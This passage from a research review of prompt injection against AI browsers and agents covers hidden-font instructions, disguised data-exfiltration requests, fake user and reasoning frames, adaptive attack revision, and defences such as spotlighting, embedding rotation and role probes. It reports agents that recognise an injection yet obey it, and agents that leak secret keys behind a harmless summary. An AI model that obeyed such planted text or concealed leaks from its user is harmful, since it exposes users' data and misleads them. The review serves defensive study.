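Xiong and colleagues suggest that the markup in HTML interfered with the instructions. That would fit Khodayari and colleagues' finding that models obeyed injections more often in plain text than in HTML. Repeating the instruction raised the success rate from 10% to as much as 50%.

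They also gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet access to a Gmail account and tested whether a hidden instruction could make it email personal details from earlier in the conversation to an attacker. Blunt requests worked for 50% of names and 43.33% of phone numbers but never for Social Security or credit card numbers. When the researchers disguised the request as something harmless, such as making a backup, the rates rose to 91.67% for names, 20% for Social Security numbers and 30% for card numbers. Oddly, their statistical analysis found that the sensitivity of the information had a significant effect but the disguise did not.

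The models are old. The font kept people from noticing the instruction, but it probably had little effect on whether the models followed it, because the extracted text is the same in any font.

### A warning the assistant couldn't give

The trick also works in reverse: the stored text can be harmless while the screen shows a harmful message. LayerX, a browser security company, built a page that contained video game fan fiction and apparent gibberish. The page's font turned the gibberish into readable English and the fan fiction into nonsense. The page hid the nonsense by shrinking it to one pixel and colouring it to match the background. Visitors saw only a message inviting them to follow steps to find a secret related to the game. Those steps would have given an attacker remote control of their computer.

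LayerX asked 11 assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Grok, Perplexity and Brave's Leo, whether the page was safe. All of them missed the danger, and many encouraged the user to follow the instructions. The assistants worked from the HTML, so they could read the fan fiction but not the instructions. The characters that encoded the instructions were in their input, but without the font they couldn't tell how those characters would appear on screen.

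LayerX ran the tests in December 2025, and Malwarebytes' *Researchers found font-rendering trick to hide malicious commands* (2026) reported the findings the following March. Most companies told LayerX that the problem was outside the scope of their security programmes, often because it relied on social engineering (tricking a person into doing something harmful).

| Company | Response, according to LayerX |
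|---|---|
| Microsoft | Accepted the report and fixed the problem |
| Google | Accepted it as high priority, then closed it in January 2026 as too reliant on social engineering |
| Anthropic | Out of scope, as social engineering |
| OpenAI | Out of scope, without enough impact |
| xAI | Out of scope, as an issue with the model |
| Dia | Out of scope, unless an injection steals data or acts without permission |
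| Perplexity | A known limitation of language models |

The companies have a point, because the page doesn't take over the assistant and nothing happens unless the user carries out the steps. A visitor also couldn't copy the commands in the usual way, since copying the text would produce the gibberish. But the user in this scenario sensibly asked for a second opinion, and the assistant said the page was safe without seeing it as the user did. LayerX recommends that an assistant avoid calling a page safe if it can't render it. That would be an easy improvement and wouldn't require decoding any fonts.

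Training a model to refuse instructions in web pages wouldn't help here, because the page contained no instructions for the assistant. The assistant mistakenly treated the HTML as a complete account of what the user saw.

### What rendering fixes

A screenshot would solve both font problems. The model would receive the same shapes the person sees, so it could read LayerX's dangerous steps and wouldn't get the instructions that Xiong and colleagues hid. A screenshot also leaves out off-screen text and invisible Unicode characters.

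It also removes useful hidden text, such as labels for screen readers. An agent that looks at screenshots may still use the HTML. SeeAct, the agent that Dai and colleagues studied most closely, decides what to do next from a screenshot, then uses the page's HTML to find the right button. Hidden text could reach the model at that second step.

LayerX recommends rendering the page, extracting its visible text and comparing that with the text in the HTML, much as some tools do with PDFs. This would catch a remapped font whichever way it was used. Software could also inspect the font's table for letters with the wrong shapes, although this could flag some legitimate sites that use fonts to draw icons in place of letters.

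Neither check would catch an attack that contains no text. Dai and colleagues considered an attacker who controls one advertising image on an otherwise trustworthy page. They generated pictures that look like ordinary adverts to a person but could steer an agent towards an action the attacker chose, such as clicking a particular button. If the image patches in the advert get very high attention scores, the rest of the page has less influence on what the agent does. The attacker needed full access to the model to design the picture, so the method is mostly limited to agents built on open models.

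A screenshot includes any instructions visible on the page, so using one wouldn't have protected Fellou, another AI browser. Chaikin and Sahib found that Fellou somewhat resisted hidden instructions but treated a page's visible text as trusted. Asking Fellou to visit a site was enough to send the site's text to its model, where that text could override what the user wanted. Brave reported this in August 2025 and published it two months later, again without recording a fix.

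## One injected instruction in several formats and places

The AI browser Fellou partly resisted instructions that its user couldn't see, but trusted visible ones. If other models behave the same way, an attacker who hides an instruction from people also makes the model less likely to follow it. But hiding it may make no difference to other models. The obvious test is to hide an instruction in one copy of a page, leave it visible in another, and compare what a model does over several hundred runs. A few experiments come close, but each either changes something else too or has too few runs.

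### Hidden attacks are easier to detect

In *BrowseSafe*, Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025) tested how well models detect injections in different parts of a page. They generated 14,719 web pages, some clean and some with an injection, and gave the HTML to more than 20 combinations of models and settings. They scored models by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of injected pages a model flags and the share of clean pages it doesn't flag, so guessing would score 50%.

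The models' balanced accuracy averaged between 87% and 92% on injections in five hidden places, including comments, invisible form fields and data attributes (parts of an HTML tag where scripts store information). On visible injections, it averaged between 69% and 81%. Nearly all of the visible injections were in paragraphs, where the average was about 75%. If the clean pages were the same in both cases, a 16-point gap in balanced accuracy means that the share of attacks the models caught was about 32 points lower for visible injections.

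The hidden and visible injections differed in wording as well as place, so the results don't show that hiding an instruction makes models suspicious. The researchers' software inserted the hidden injections directly, whereas for the visible ones a language model rewrote part of the page so that the instruction matched the page's subject and style. Wording made a difference by itself, with an average of 84.6% for blunt commands and 75.3% for camouflaged ones. A hidden instruction written in the style of the page might have been just as hard to catch as a visible one.

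A detector's accuracy can also depend on which placements it saw in training. When Zhang and colleagues trained their own detector without examples from certain placements, its F1 on those placements was 0.788, compared with 0.905 for the normal version. Leaving out whole types of attack lowered F1 less, to 0.863.

The researchers added harmless comments, hidden fields and similar features to the pages so that a detector couldn't succeed by treating everything hidden as hostile. Average accuracy was about 90% on pages without these additions and about 81% on pages with three. Only 44 pages had no additions, but the drop fits the evidence from GitHub, where nearly all hidden text was harmless.

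### A clean copy of every page

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, kept most of these invented attacks and added about five times as many real ones. To find the real ones, they started with pages that a browser agent in public use had read between September 2025 and September 2026, and that a detector or a list of suspicious phrases had flagged. Removing duplicates left about 1.09 million candidates. Three language models each voted twice on whether a page contained an injection, and the researchers kept the 5.3% that got at least four of the six votes.

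These pages contained private information, so a language model replaced the names and most of the surrounding text with fiction. The researchers then inserted each original injection, word for word, into its rewritten page. The finished collection has 38,675 pairs of pages, 32,187 with injections from live sites and the rest with injections from BrowseSafe. Each page comes as HTML, Markdown, an accessibility tree and a screenshot.

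Both pages in a pair have the same text, layout and task for the agent, but only one has the injection. Researchers usually collect attacked and clean pages from different places. If most attacked pages were forum threads and most clean ones were news articles, a detector could score well by recognising forums. With paired pages, that detector would give the same answer for both and be wrong about one.

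Chen and colleagues also used the pairs to train two small detectors, together called BrowseSafe-Guard. One reads text and the other reads screenshots. Besides the usual penalty for misclassifying a page, the training adds a penalty that depends on the gap between the scores of the two pages:

penalty = ln(1 + exp(0.5 − (score of attacked page − score of clean page)))

The penalty is about 0.85 if the attacked page scores only 0.2 higher than its clean copy, and about 0.08 if it scores 3 higher. The detector therefore has to learn from whatever differs between the two pages, which should be only the injection.

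### Why this benchmark can't isolate hiding

Every injection had to appear in all four formats. If one was missing from a format, such as the screenshot, the researchers moved it elsewhere on the page and tried again. They discarded the pair after three failures. This makes the comparison between formats fairer than in Khodayari and colleagues' 5,200-run experiment, where some injections were missing from some formats.

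The same rule removes most hidden text from the benchmark, because most hidden text doesn't appear in a screenshot. In the benchmark, 246 injections are still labeled as being in comments and 586 as being in hidden text, but these labels probably record where the injections were originally. Even by those labels, only about 8% of the injections were in places that people normally can't see.

That is almost the reverse of Khodayari and colleagues' collection, in which people couldn't see about 87% of the injections. The figures differ partly because Khodayari and colleagues counted HTTP headers, which can't appear in a screenshot, while Chen and colleagues discarded injections that they couldn't make appear in one. The new collection also includes many injections in users' posts, shared documents and messages, which anyone could have read.

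### Detection in four formats

Chen and colleagues tested 16 models on the text formats, using 9,175 pairs held out from training. They tested only four models on screenshots, all fairly small. The table gives F1 for some models, with the false-positive rate in brackets.

| Detector | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 0.983 (1.4%) | 0.933 (7.4%) | 0.930 (5.8%) | 0.933 (6.1%) |
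| GPT-6 Astra | 0.916 (14.3%) | 0.913 (15.1%) | 0.916 (13.8%) | Not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.893 (21.0%) | 0.890 (21.2%) | 0.897 (19.1%) | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.889 (22.7%) | 0.901 (19.2%) | 0.907 (17.5%) | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.882 (25.3%) | 0.895 (21.0%) | 0.874 (27.6%) | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.865 (4.0%) | 0.849 (3.8%) | 0.844 (4.8%) | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.800 (45.9%) | 0.795 (33.3%) | 0.832 (26.4%) | 0.787 (28.1%) |
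| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.780 (48.4%) | 0.718 (28.8%) | 0.784 (39.5%) | 0.375 (6.7%) |

Text format made little difference for the strongest models. GPT-6 Astra's F1 varied by less than half a point out of 100. Screenshots were much harder for GPT-5.4 nano but barely harder for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so the results don't suggest a general rule about screenshots.

The format had more effect on which attacks the models caught. In Markdown, their detection rate fell by only about 4 percentage points for attacks that told the model to ignore previous instructions, but by 14 to 16 points for subtler attacks, such as those that tried to give the model a new role. GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model, caught 73.7% of attacks in its best format and 87.7% when the researchers counted an alarm in any of the three text formats as a catch. A developer who adopted that rule would also get more false alarms.

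False alarms are the main weakness of the large models. GPT-6 Astra's figures imply that it caught about 97% of the attacks in HTML, but it flagged one clean page in seven. Claude Opus 5.5 caught roughly 80% of the attacks and flagged only about one clean page in 25. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to answer for more than a quarter of the pages, including many clean ones.

Even a low false-positive rate would produce far more false alarms than real detections on the open web, where Khodayari and colleagues found only one affected page in 124,000. At the rates in the table, GPT-6 Astra would wrongly flag about 17,800 of 124,000 pages in HTML, and BrowseSafe-Guard about 1,700. The rates may be lower on ordinary pages, because the clean pages here are copies of pages that a detector or phrase list had already flagged, and they may contain more text that looks like an instruction.

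BrowseSafe-Guard costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the large models. Its accuracy is impressive for its size, but unlike the other models, it was trained on pages from the same collection as the test pages. It also did best in HTML, the format in which the researchers inserted the injections. A detector that learns from the difference between two pages would also learn any trace the insertion left, much as one model in the CrackedPDFs study relied partly on markers left by the benchmark's software. Chen and colleagues' results don't show whether this happened.

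### Flagging an instruction and following it anyway

The researchers then gave 15 of the models each attacked page in Markdown, with an ordinary task to do and tools for opening links, sending email, submitting forms and saving notes. Another model judged whether they followed the injection. The models followed the injection in 11,035 cases. In 8,182 of these (74%), the same model had correctly flagged the page when asked to look for injections.

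| Model | Pages on which it flagged the injection and also followed it |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 12.7% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 6.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.6% |

The 74% figure is not very surprising, because a model that flags 97% of all attacks will probably have flagged nearly all of those it follows, even if detecting attacks and resisting them are unrelated abilities. The table is more informative because it shows that models with similar detection scores can behave very differently. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 detected injections about equally well, but Sonnet 5 had ten times as many cases in which it both flagged an injection and followed it.

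The two tests put the models in different situations. For detection, the prompt told the model to act as a security classifier and explained what injections look like. For the task, it told the model to carry out every step itself without stopping for confirmation, and the user then asked it to "complete everything that needs to be done for this". That request could reasonably be read as including some of the page's instructions. The researchers also ran the tests separately, so a model doing the task hadn't just classified the page as dangerous. Khodayari and colleagues' experiment gives more direct evidence that models can recognize an injection and still obey it, because in six runs models reported the injection to the user and followed it anyway.

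The judge also had a low threshold, counting any movement towards the instruction, including an attempted tool call or a change of tone or language that only the injection had asked for. A separate test on 1,024 tasks counted an attack as successful only if it achieved the attacker's goal, and the original injections succeeded against Sonnet 5 2.05% of the time. So the 19.7% doesn't mean that Sonnet 5 would hand over someone's data on a fifth of attacked pages.

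Still, a model may recognise an injection and follow it anyway. One remedy is to check each page separately before the agent reads it. Anthropic does something similar for its browser agent. Classifiers look for commands in hidden text, altered images and deceptive buttons, and change Claude's behaviour when they find one.

### What happens when the attacker can try again

The original injections rarely achieved the attacker's goals, but the people who wrote them had no chance to improve them. In the test on 1,024 tasks, Chen and colleagues also had software revise each injection after a failure, for up to 64 attempts in total.

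| Agent | Original injection succeeded | Succeeded within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% |

Many of these attacks only changed the agent's answer. When the goal was to change something outside the answer, such as a file or a message, the rate was 7.90% for Sonnet 5 and 28.52% for GPT-5.5, but between 59% and 91% for the other five models.

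The researchers also used BrowseSafe-Guard to screen pages for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. It blocked 94.53% of the original injections, but the revised attacks still succeeded on 84.18% of tasks, down from 93.55% without the filter. The filter also reduced the share of clean tasks the agent completed from 97.85% to 91.21%.

An attacker who publishes one page and waits for visitors doesn't get 64 attempts with a full record of what went wrong, but can often practise on the same model beforehand. The results therefore show how far current models are from resisting a determined attacker, while the low rates for the original injections are closer to what an agent encounters on the web today.

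A user may not notice when one of these attacks works. With BrowseSafe-Guard running, 194 attacks changed something outside the answer, and in 182 of those the agent also completed the user's task.

### Hidden files in a shared workspace

*APEX-Harm* (Yang, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few papers to compare visible and hidden attacks directly. Its agents did banking, legal and consulting tasks in simulated offices with 115 to 328 files, along with email, chat and calendars. The attacker could add files to the workspace.

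The researchers chose ten attacks for the comparison. Five used a file containing an instruction, and five used a text file that told the agent to run a malicious program. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash each faced every attack twice, once with ordinary file names and once with names that began with a dot, for 40 runs in all. Many systems leave files with dot names out of normal folder listings. Only references to the file names changed in the contents.

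Hiding the files reduced the number of runs in which the agents read the instructions from 10 of 10 to 8 for GPT-5.6 Sol and to 9 for Gemini. The number of successful attacks stayed at 2 of 10 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4 of 10 for Gemini. With the files hidden, one fewer plain instruction succeeded against Gemini, but one more malicious program did.

This is weak evidence that hiding makes no difference. Each condition had 6 successes in 20 runs, so if we treat the runs as independent, the true difference could be as large as 28 percentage points in either direction. Hiding could have halved or nearly doubled the success rate without the researchers detecting it. They would have needed about 300 runs in each condition to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 20%.

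The experiment also tests a kind of hiding that differs from white text on a web page. A person looking through the folder might miss the file, but anyone who opened it would see the whole text. An agent that lists all the files sees the dot at the start of its name, which is at most a faint clue that somebody wanted to conceal it.

Effects were much larger in other comparisons in the study. Yang and colleagues put instructions either in a new file whose name matched the task or inside a file that an agent had read in an earlier run. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the attack succeeded in 10 of 20 runs using the new file and in none using the existing file. With Gemini 3.6 Flash, the figures were 15 and 2. The agents read the instruction less often when it was in an existing file, which explains part of the difference but probably not all of it, since Gemini read one version of the existing-file attack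 in 12 runs and followed it in only 2.

What the instruction asks for could matter even more. DeepSeek V4 Flash followed 15 of 16 instructions to put confidential information in a shared folder or calendar, where an unauthorised colleague could find it. It followed only 1 of 14 instructions to send something outside the company or visit an outside link. It had read the instruction in all 30 runs. These samples are small too, but a gap this wide is very unlikely to be due to chance.

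### Titles, descriptions and links

A small model followed almost every injected instruction, and where the instruction appeared on the page made little difference. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Qwen2.5 7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, and asked it to summarise web pages. Software fetched each page automatically and put its title, description, body text and link text into the model's input, along with a secret key. An instruction in one of those four parts of the page told the agent to send the key to an outside address.

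In the simplest version, the attack succeeded in all 30 runs when the instruction was in the title, the body or the text of a link, and in 29 of 30 when it was in the page's description, which browsers don't display. The agent made no such requests in 120 runs with clean pages. Because nearly every attack succeeded, we can't tell from these results whether the model treats visible and invisible places differently.

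A harder version asked the agent to send the key in four pieces, and here the places did differ:

| Place | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| Title | 52 of 60 |
| Body text | 48 of 60 |
| Link text | 46 of 60 |
| Page description | 39 of 60 |

The gap between the title and the description is probably not just chance, but it may have come from the order or labelling of the text. The experiment wasn't designed to test visibility, and its results combine body-text attacks in visible and hidden elements. The model is also very weak by current standards, and the researchers deliberately made the attack easy by putting the key directly in its input. We can't assume that GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 would show the same pattern.

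In 95% of the study's successful attacks, the agent's final answer was harmless, so the user saw an ordinary summary with no sign that the key had been stolen. Lan and colleagues detected the thefts by recording the agent's network requests.

They also tried several defences against the simplest attack. Marking the page's text as untrusted data made no difference, and the agent still sent the key in all 30 runs. Telling the agent never to follow instructions from web content reduced the success rate to 67%, and doing both reduced it to 57%. Allowing requests only to a list of approved addresses stopped every attack, although the agent still tried to send the key each time.

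## How models judge who is speaking

In Lan and colleagues' experiment, labelling a page's text as untrusted data did not change whether a small model obeyed it. Developers of larger models put a lot of effort into training them to give text more or less authority according to its role tag, and researchers have recently looked inside some models to find out how well this works.

### Training a model to rank its sources

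*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) sets out the basic method at OpenAI. The system message, which contains the developer's standing instructions, ranks highest, followed by the user's messages, the model's own earlier output, and finally tool results, which include web pages.

The ranking matters only when instructions conflict, because a model that ignored everything except the system message would be useless. For example, a model that the developer has told to sell cars should speak Spanish if the user asks it to, but if the user tells it to sell a car for a dollar, it should refuse or carry on as before.

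The researchers wrote training examples for both compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible ones, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts, put the parts at different levels, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the request whole. For conflicting ones, they trained it to give the answer it would have given without seeing the lower-ranking instruction. They also trained another model by trial and error to write injections that fooled the target model, and put these into search results. They treated every instruction on a web page as conflicting, although they recognised that some, such as "click here" beside a basketball score, are harmless.

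Wallace and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023. Training improved its resistance on all their main tests, by up to 63%. Resistance also improved by up to 34% against kinds of attack left out of the training, including injections in the results of tools other than the browser. Simply describing the ranking in the system message worked much less well. The trained model sometimes refused harmless requests that resembled attacks. The researchers expected that powerful attacks would still succeed.

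Ordinary training data also teaches models to follow the system message. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that in records of past conversations, models nearly always do what the system message asks. Labelling mistakes are therefore dangerous, because a trained model gives more influence to anything under a privileged tag. A later paper, *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), refines the ranking to five levels and, during training, accounts for how severe each violation is.

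Good results on such tests don't show why a model resists attacks. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) distinguishes two possible reasons. The model may identify the words as coming from a tool, which would protect it however an attacker phrased them. Or it may recognise a familiar type of attack, which protects it only until someone thinks of a new one. Recognising attacks also inconveniences users, because a model that has learned to treat requests to upload files as suspicious will treat its own user's requests the same way.

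### Measuring "Userness"

Ye and colleagues built a tool called a role probe to find out which source a model attributes text to. A model processes text in stages called layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token. A probe is a simple classifier that uses those numbers to estimate something about the token.

Training a probe on ordinary conversations wouldn't work well here. Text under the user tag usually sounds like a user, so the probe could learn to recognise the style and ignore the tag. The researchers avoided this by keeping the words the same:

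1. They took 250 passages of general text for each model, none of them written as instructions or conversation.
2. They put every passage under five different tags: system, user, the model's private reasoning, the model's answer, and tool result.
3. They ran all 1,250 versions through the model and recorded its numbers for each token in the passages, leaving out the tags themselves.
4. They trained a linear classifier to work out from a token's numbers which tag the passage was under.

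Only the effect of the tag could help the classifier, because nothing else differed. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for each role. It then turns the scores into probabilities with the same kind of formula that models use for attention:

Userness of a token = exp(user score) / sum of exp(score) over all the roles

Userness is the estimated probability that the model represents a token as user text. Toolness is the same estimate for tool results, and CoTness for the model's own reasoning, or chain of thought.

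The researchers first tried the probe on a conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model. The model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness, so the probe worked on real dialogue. The figure was still 83% when they removed all the tags. When they put the whole conversation under the user tag, the reasoning scored 85% for CoTness and only 2% for Userness.

They then took people's messages from 200 conversations with AI assistants and measured them in four open models, first under the correct user tag and then under a tool tag.

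| Model | Userness under user tag | Userness under tool tag | Toolness under tool tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Userness fell by between 3 and 12 percentage points. It would have fallen close to zero if the tag had determined how the models represented the text.

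Position seems to be the main cue for system messages. In gpt-oss-20b, text at the beginning of the input scored close to 100% for "Systemness" even without a tag, while a correctly tagged system message that began 100 tokens in scored about 5%.

### The same command in 212 frames

Ye and colleagues next tested whether Userness predicts obedience. They added a command to a Wikipedia page, telling the reader to upload a file of secret keys to an outside server, and asked an agent running on gpt-oss-20b to summarise the page. The command stayed the same in every test, but the text around it was one of 212 frames. Some frames stated that the text came from the user, some attributed it to a tool or to the model, and others imitated the markers that chat systems use. They measured the Userness of the command alone.

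In 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest, and the rate rose fairly steadily in between. Frames that claimed to come from the user were 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness. So a web page can apparently gain some of the user's authority just by claiming to come from the user. This makes it more plausible that a made-up administrator tag helped the Gemini email attack, as Figueroa suggested.

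Userness also predicted success among frames with the same claimed source. In the researchers' statistical model, a 20-percentage-point rise in Userness multiplied the odds of success by about 3.3. But at equal Userness, frames presented as coming from the user still had 2.3 times the odds of success of frames presented as coming from the model, so the probe did not measure everything that made the user frames effective.

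One of the neutral frames was a display:none block. The researchers used it as a control, along with filler such as "lorem ipsum", so they evidently didn't expect hiding text to affect how the model identified the speaker. The controls mostly had low Userness, but we can't tell from this what effect hiding had on its own.

An attacker can also imitate the model's own reasoning. In another test, the researchers gave agents web pages containing a command to upload secret keys. The user had explicitly warned the agents about malicious commands in the page. The command alone worked at most 2% of the time on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where it worked 26% of the time. Adding a paragraph of fake reasoning for why the upload was allowed raised the rates to between 56% and 70%.

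The style of the fake reasoning mattered far more than its logic. Requests for harmful information that included forged reasoning succeeded 61% of the time on average. Rewriting the same argument in ordinary prose reduced this to 10%. Replacing a plausible justification with an absurd one, such as that the user had a lucky coin, made almost no difference.

### How far the probes can be trusted

The probe results come from four open models with roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the 1,000 attempts all used one of them. Outsiders can't run probes on closed models such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The forged reasoning worked on some closed models, including GPT-5, but those models are now well behind the current ones.

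The link between Userness and attack success is also a correlation. Each frame changed the words around the command as well as its Userness, and those words may have influenced the model in some other way. The rewriting experiment is stronger evidence because it shows that style causes attacks to succeed, but it doesn't prove that style works by changing the role the model assigns to the text. To test that directly, researchers would need to change the model's internal representation without changing the words.

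Ye and colleagues conclude that models fail to perceive roles, rather than perceiving them correctly and disobeying the ranking. That probably explains many attacks but not all, since models sometimes flag an injection and follow it anyway. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) examined 634 cases in which a probe correctly detected that Qwen3-8B had been exposed to an injection. In 47% of them, the model explicitly recognised the risk but failed to act defensively.

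Gupta and Tembey also adapted the role probe to two newer open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma 4 26B, and compared it with four other ways of detecting injections from a model's internal numbers. They used 2,000 attacks on each model and 1,000 harmless inputs. They graded each method by the chance that it would score a random attack higher than a random harmless input, so guessing would get 0.5.

The role probe scored 0.82 on Qwen and 0.80 on Gemma for attacks that succeeded, and 0.63 and 0.76 for attacks that failed. This supports the idea that successful injections look more like privileged text to the model. But a method that measured how much attention shifted away from the user's task did better on successful attacks, scoring 0.95 and 0.89. The probe results also don't quite test the original claim, because Gupta and Tembey measured Systemness instead of Userness, and their untrusted text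 was inside the user's message rather than in a tool result.

### Looking like a bank, sounding like a user

Models that judge text by its style resemble people who trust a website because it looks right. Attackers can't easily fake the address bar that people see or the role tags that models read, but anyone can imitate appearance or style, which often has more influence. A good imitation can even be more convincing than the original. In gpt-oss-20b, forged reasoning scored 79% for CoTness, compared with 68% for the model's real reasoning. Similarly, most of Dhamija's participants rejected a plain but genuine E*Trade page.

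People and models make different mistakes about what they read. Someone who types a password into a fake bank site is wrong about who owns the site, but still knows that the words are on a web page. A model can represent words on a web page as a request from its user, or as its own thinking. People do sometimes forget where they heard something, but they don't mistake a stranger's website for their own thoughts as they read it.

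A developer also has more possible remedies than a bank, which can only ask its customers to check the address bar. The developer can change the text before the model receives it or change how the model represents it.

### Marking untrusted text

The simplest defences alter the untrusted text. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024), Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft tested three such defences. With each, they told the model how to recognise the untrusted text and never to follow instructions in it.

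- **Delimiting** puts a special symbol before and after the document.
- **Datamarking** puts a special character between all the words, in place of the spaces.
- **Encoding** rewrites the whole document in a standard code such as base64, which the model has to decode as it reads.

Delimiting at best shows the model where the document begins and ends, and an attacker who learns the symbols can add a false ending. Datamarking puts a marker beside every word to show that it belongs to the document.

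The researchers wrote 1,000 documents with simple injections that told the model to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised them, delimiting roughly halved the attack success rate. Datamarking reduced it from about 50% to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to zero. Datamarking didn't affect the model's performance on ordinary language tasks. Encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at them because it often decoded the text badly, though GPT-4 could mostly handle encoded text.

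These injections were all variations on one idea, and nobody had adjusted them to get past the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to get past 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of these defences originally had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

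Spotlighting was one of the 12. In a set of simulated agent tasks, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but attacks that an automated search had repeatedly revised succeeded more than 95% of the time. Participants in an online contest found another 265 attacks that worked. A common trick was to present the malicious action as a required step before the user's task, which gives the model a reason to perform it even if it is working only on that task.

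The version that Nasr and colleagues describe used special markers to set off blocks of text, which sounds closest to delimiting. Hines and colleagues had advised against delimiting because the other two methods worked better. Encoding might not fail as badly, but a model that decodes a document still processes the attacker's argument, and a false claim that a step is necessary could be just as persuasive after decoding.

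Spotlighting may also work for a different reason than its inventors intended. Google's Gemini team tried a version that inserted a marker into emails every eight characters. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that this worked mainly by breaking up the tokens in phrases that trigger an injection. If so, the marker protected the model more by making the command harder to read than by identifying the text's source. Invisible characters inside "funding" disrupted the word for spam filters in a similar way.

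### Building the source into the model

Other defences record the source outside the text, where an attacker can't write. A model begins by converting each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. In an ordinary model, the word "send" has the same embedding whether it comes from the user or from a web page, so the model has to infer the source from the surrounding tokens. Wallace and colleagues suggested using special embeddings for each level of their ranking.

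*Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) adds a learned set of numbers to each token's embedding, depending on the token's source. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) instead rotates the embeddings of untrusted text by 90 degrees. It splits each embedding into pairs of numbers and changes every pair (a, b) to (−b, a), so (0.3, 0.8) becomes (−0.8, 0.3). The rotation preserves all the information in the embedding, but the model receives instructions and data in different forms from the start.

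Zverev and colleagues applied this to six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They trained them on about 52,000 ordinary instruction-following examples that contained no attacks. They trained the comparison models the same way, with special tokens marking the instructions and data.

| Set of indirect attacks | Success with ordinary embeddings | Success with rotated embeddings |
|---|---|---|
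| BIPIA, text tasks | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code tasks | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, familiar attacks | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, unfamiliar attacks | 45% | 36% |

The averages combine very different results for different models. On the familiar StruQ attacks, rotation reduced the rate from 33.4% to 9.6% for Mistral 7B but hardly changed it for Llama 2 7B. The earlier method of adding numbers did little better overall than ordinary embeddings, although its inventors had reported clear gains, possibly because some of their models had also learned the instruction hierarchy.

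Zverev and colleagues also ran a test close to the direct one missing from the work on role probes. They gave a model trained with rotation the same injected words in the same place, but with the embeddings normally used for instructions. The model then followed the injections almost twice as often. Because the words were identical, the change in how the model represented their source must have caused the difference. It is unclear whether role confusion has the same effect in ordinary models, which never learned to identify a source from the embedding.

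A source signal added at the beginning can fade as the model processes the text. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) adds it again at later layers. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, use the source to change the attention scores. Their software labels every token as coming from the developer, the model, the user or an outside source. The model then adds a learned number to each attention score based on the labels of the two tokens. This number is strongly negative when the model's answer attends to outside text.

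Suppose three tokens have attention scores of 5, 2 and 0. The first would normally get about 95% of the weight. If it comes from a web page and the model subtracts 4 from its score, its weight falls to about 24%, so it can still inform the answer but no longer dominates it.

Zhang, Huang and Gu report attack success rates near zero on four sets of attacks, and say the model followed ordinary instructions about as well as before. They also say it withstood attackers who had full access to it and designed attacks against this defence, a much harder test than most defences have faced. Even so, the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke are a good reason to wait for outsiders to test this one. The design also has a tension, because an assistant can't summarise a web page without paying attention to it.

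All of these methods depend on the application labelling the text correctly. If a student pastes an assignment containing a teacher's invisible request into a chatbot, the application labels the request as the user's text. A model that always treated text according to its label would then have even more reason to follow the request.

### Keeping the decision away from the page

CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, builds on Simon Willison's idea of dividing the work between two models to keep instructions and data apart. One model plans the task without seeing any untrusted text, and the other reads the untrusted text but can't use tools.

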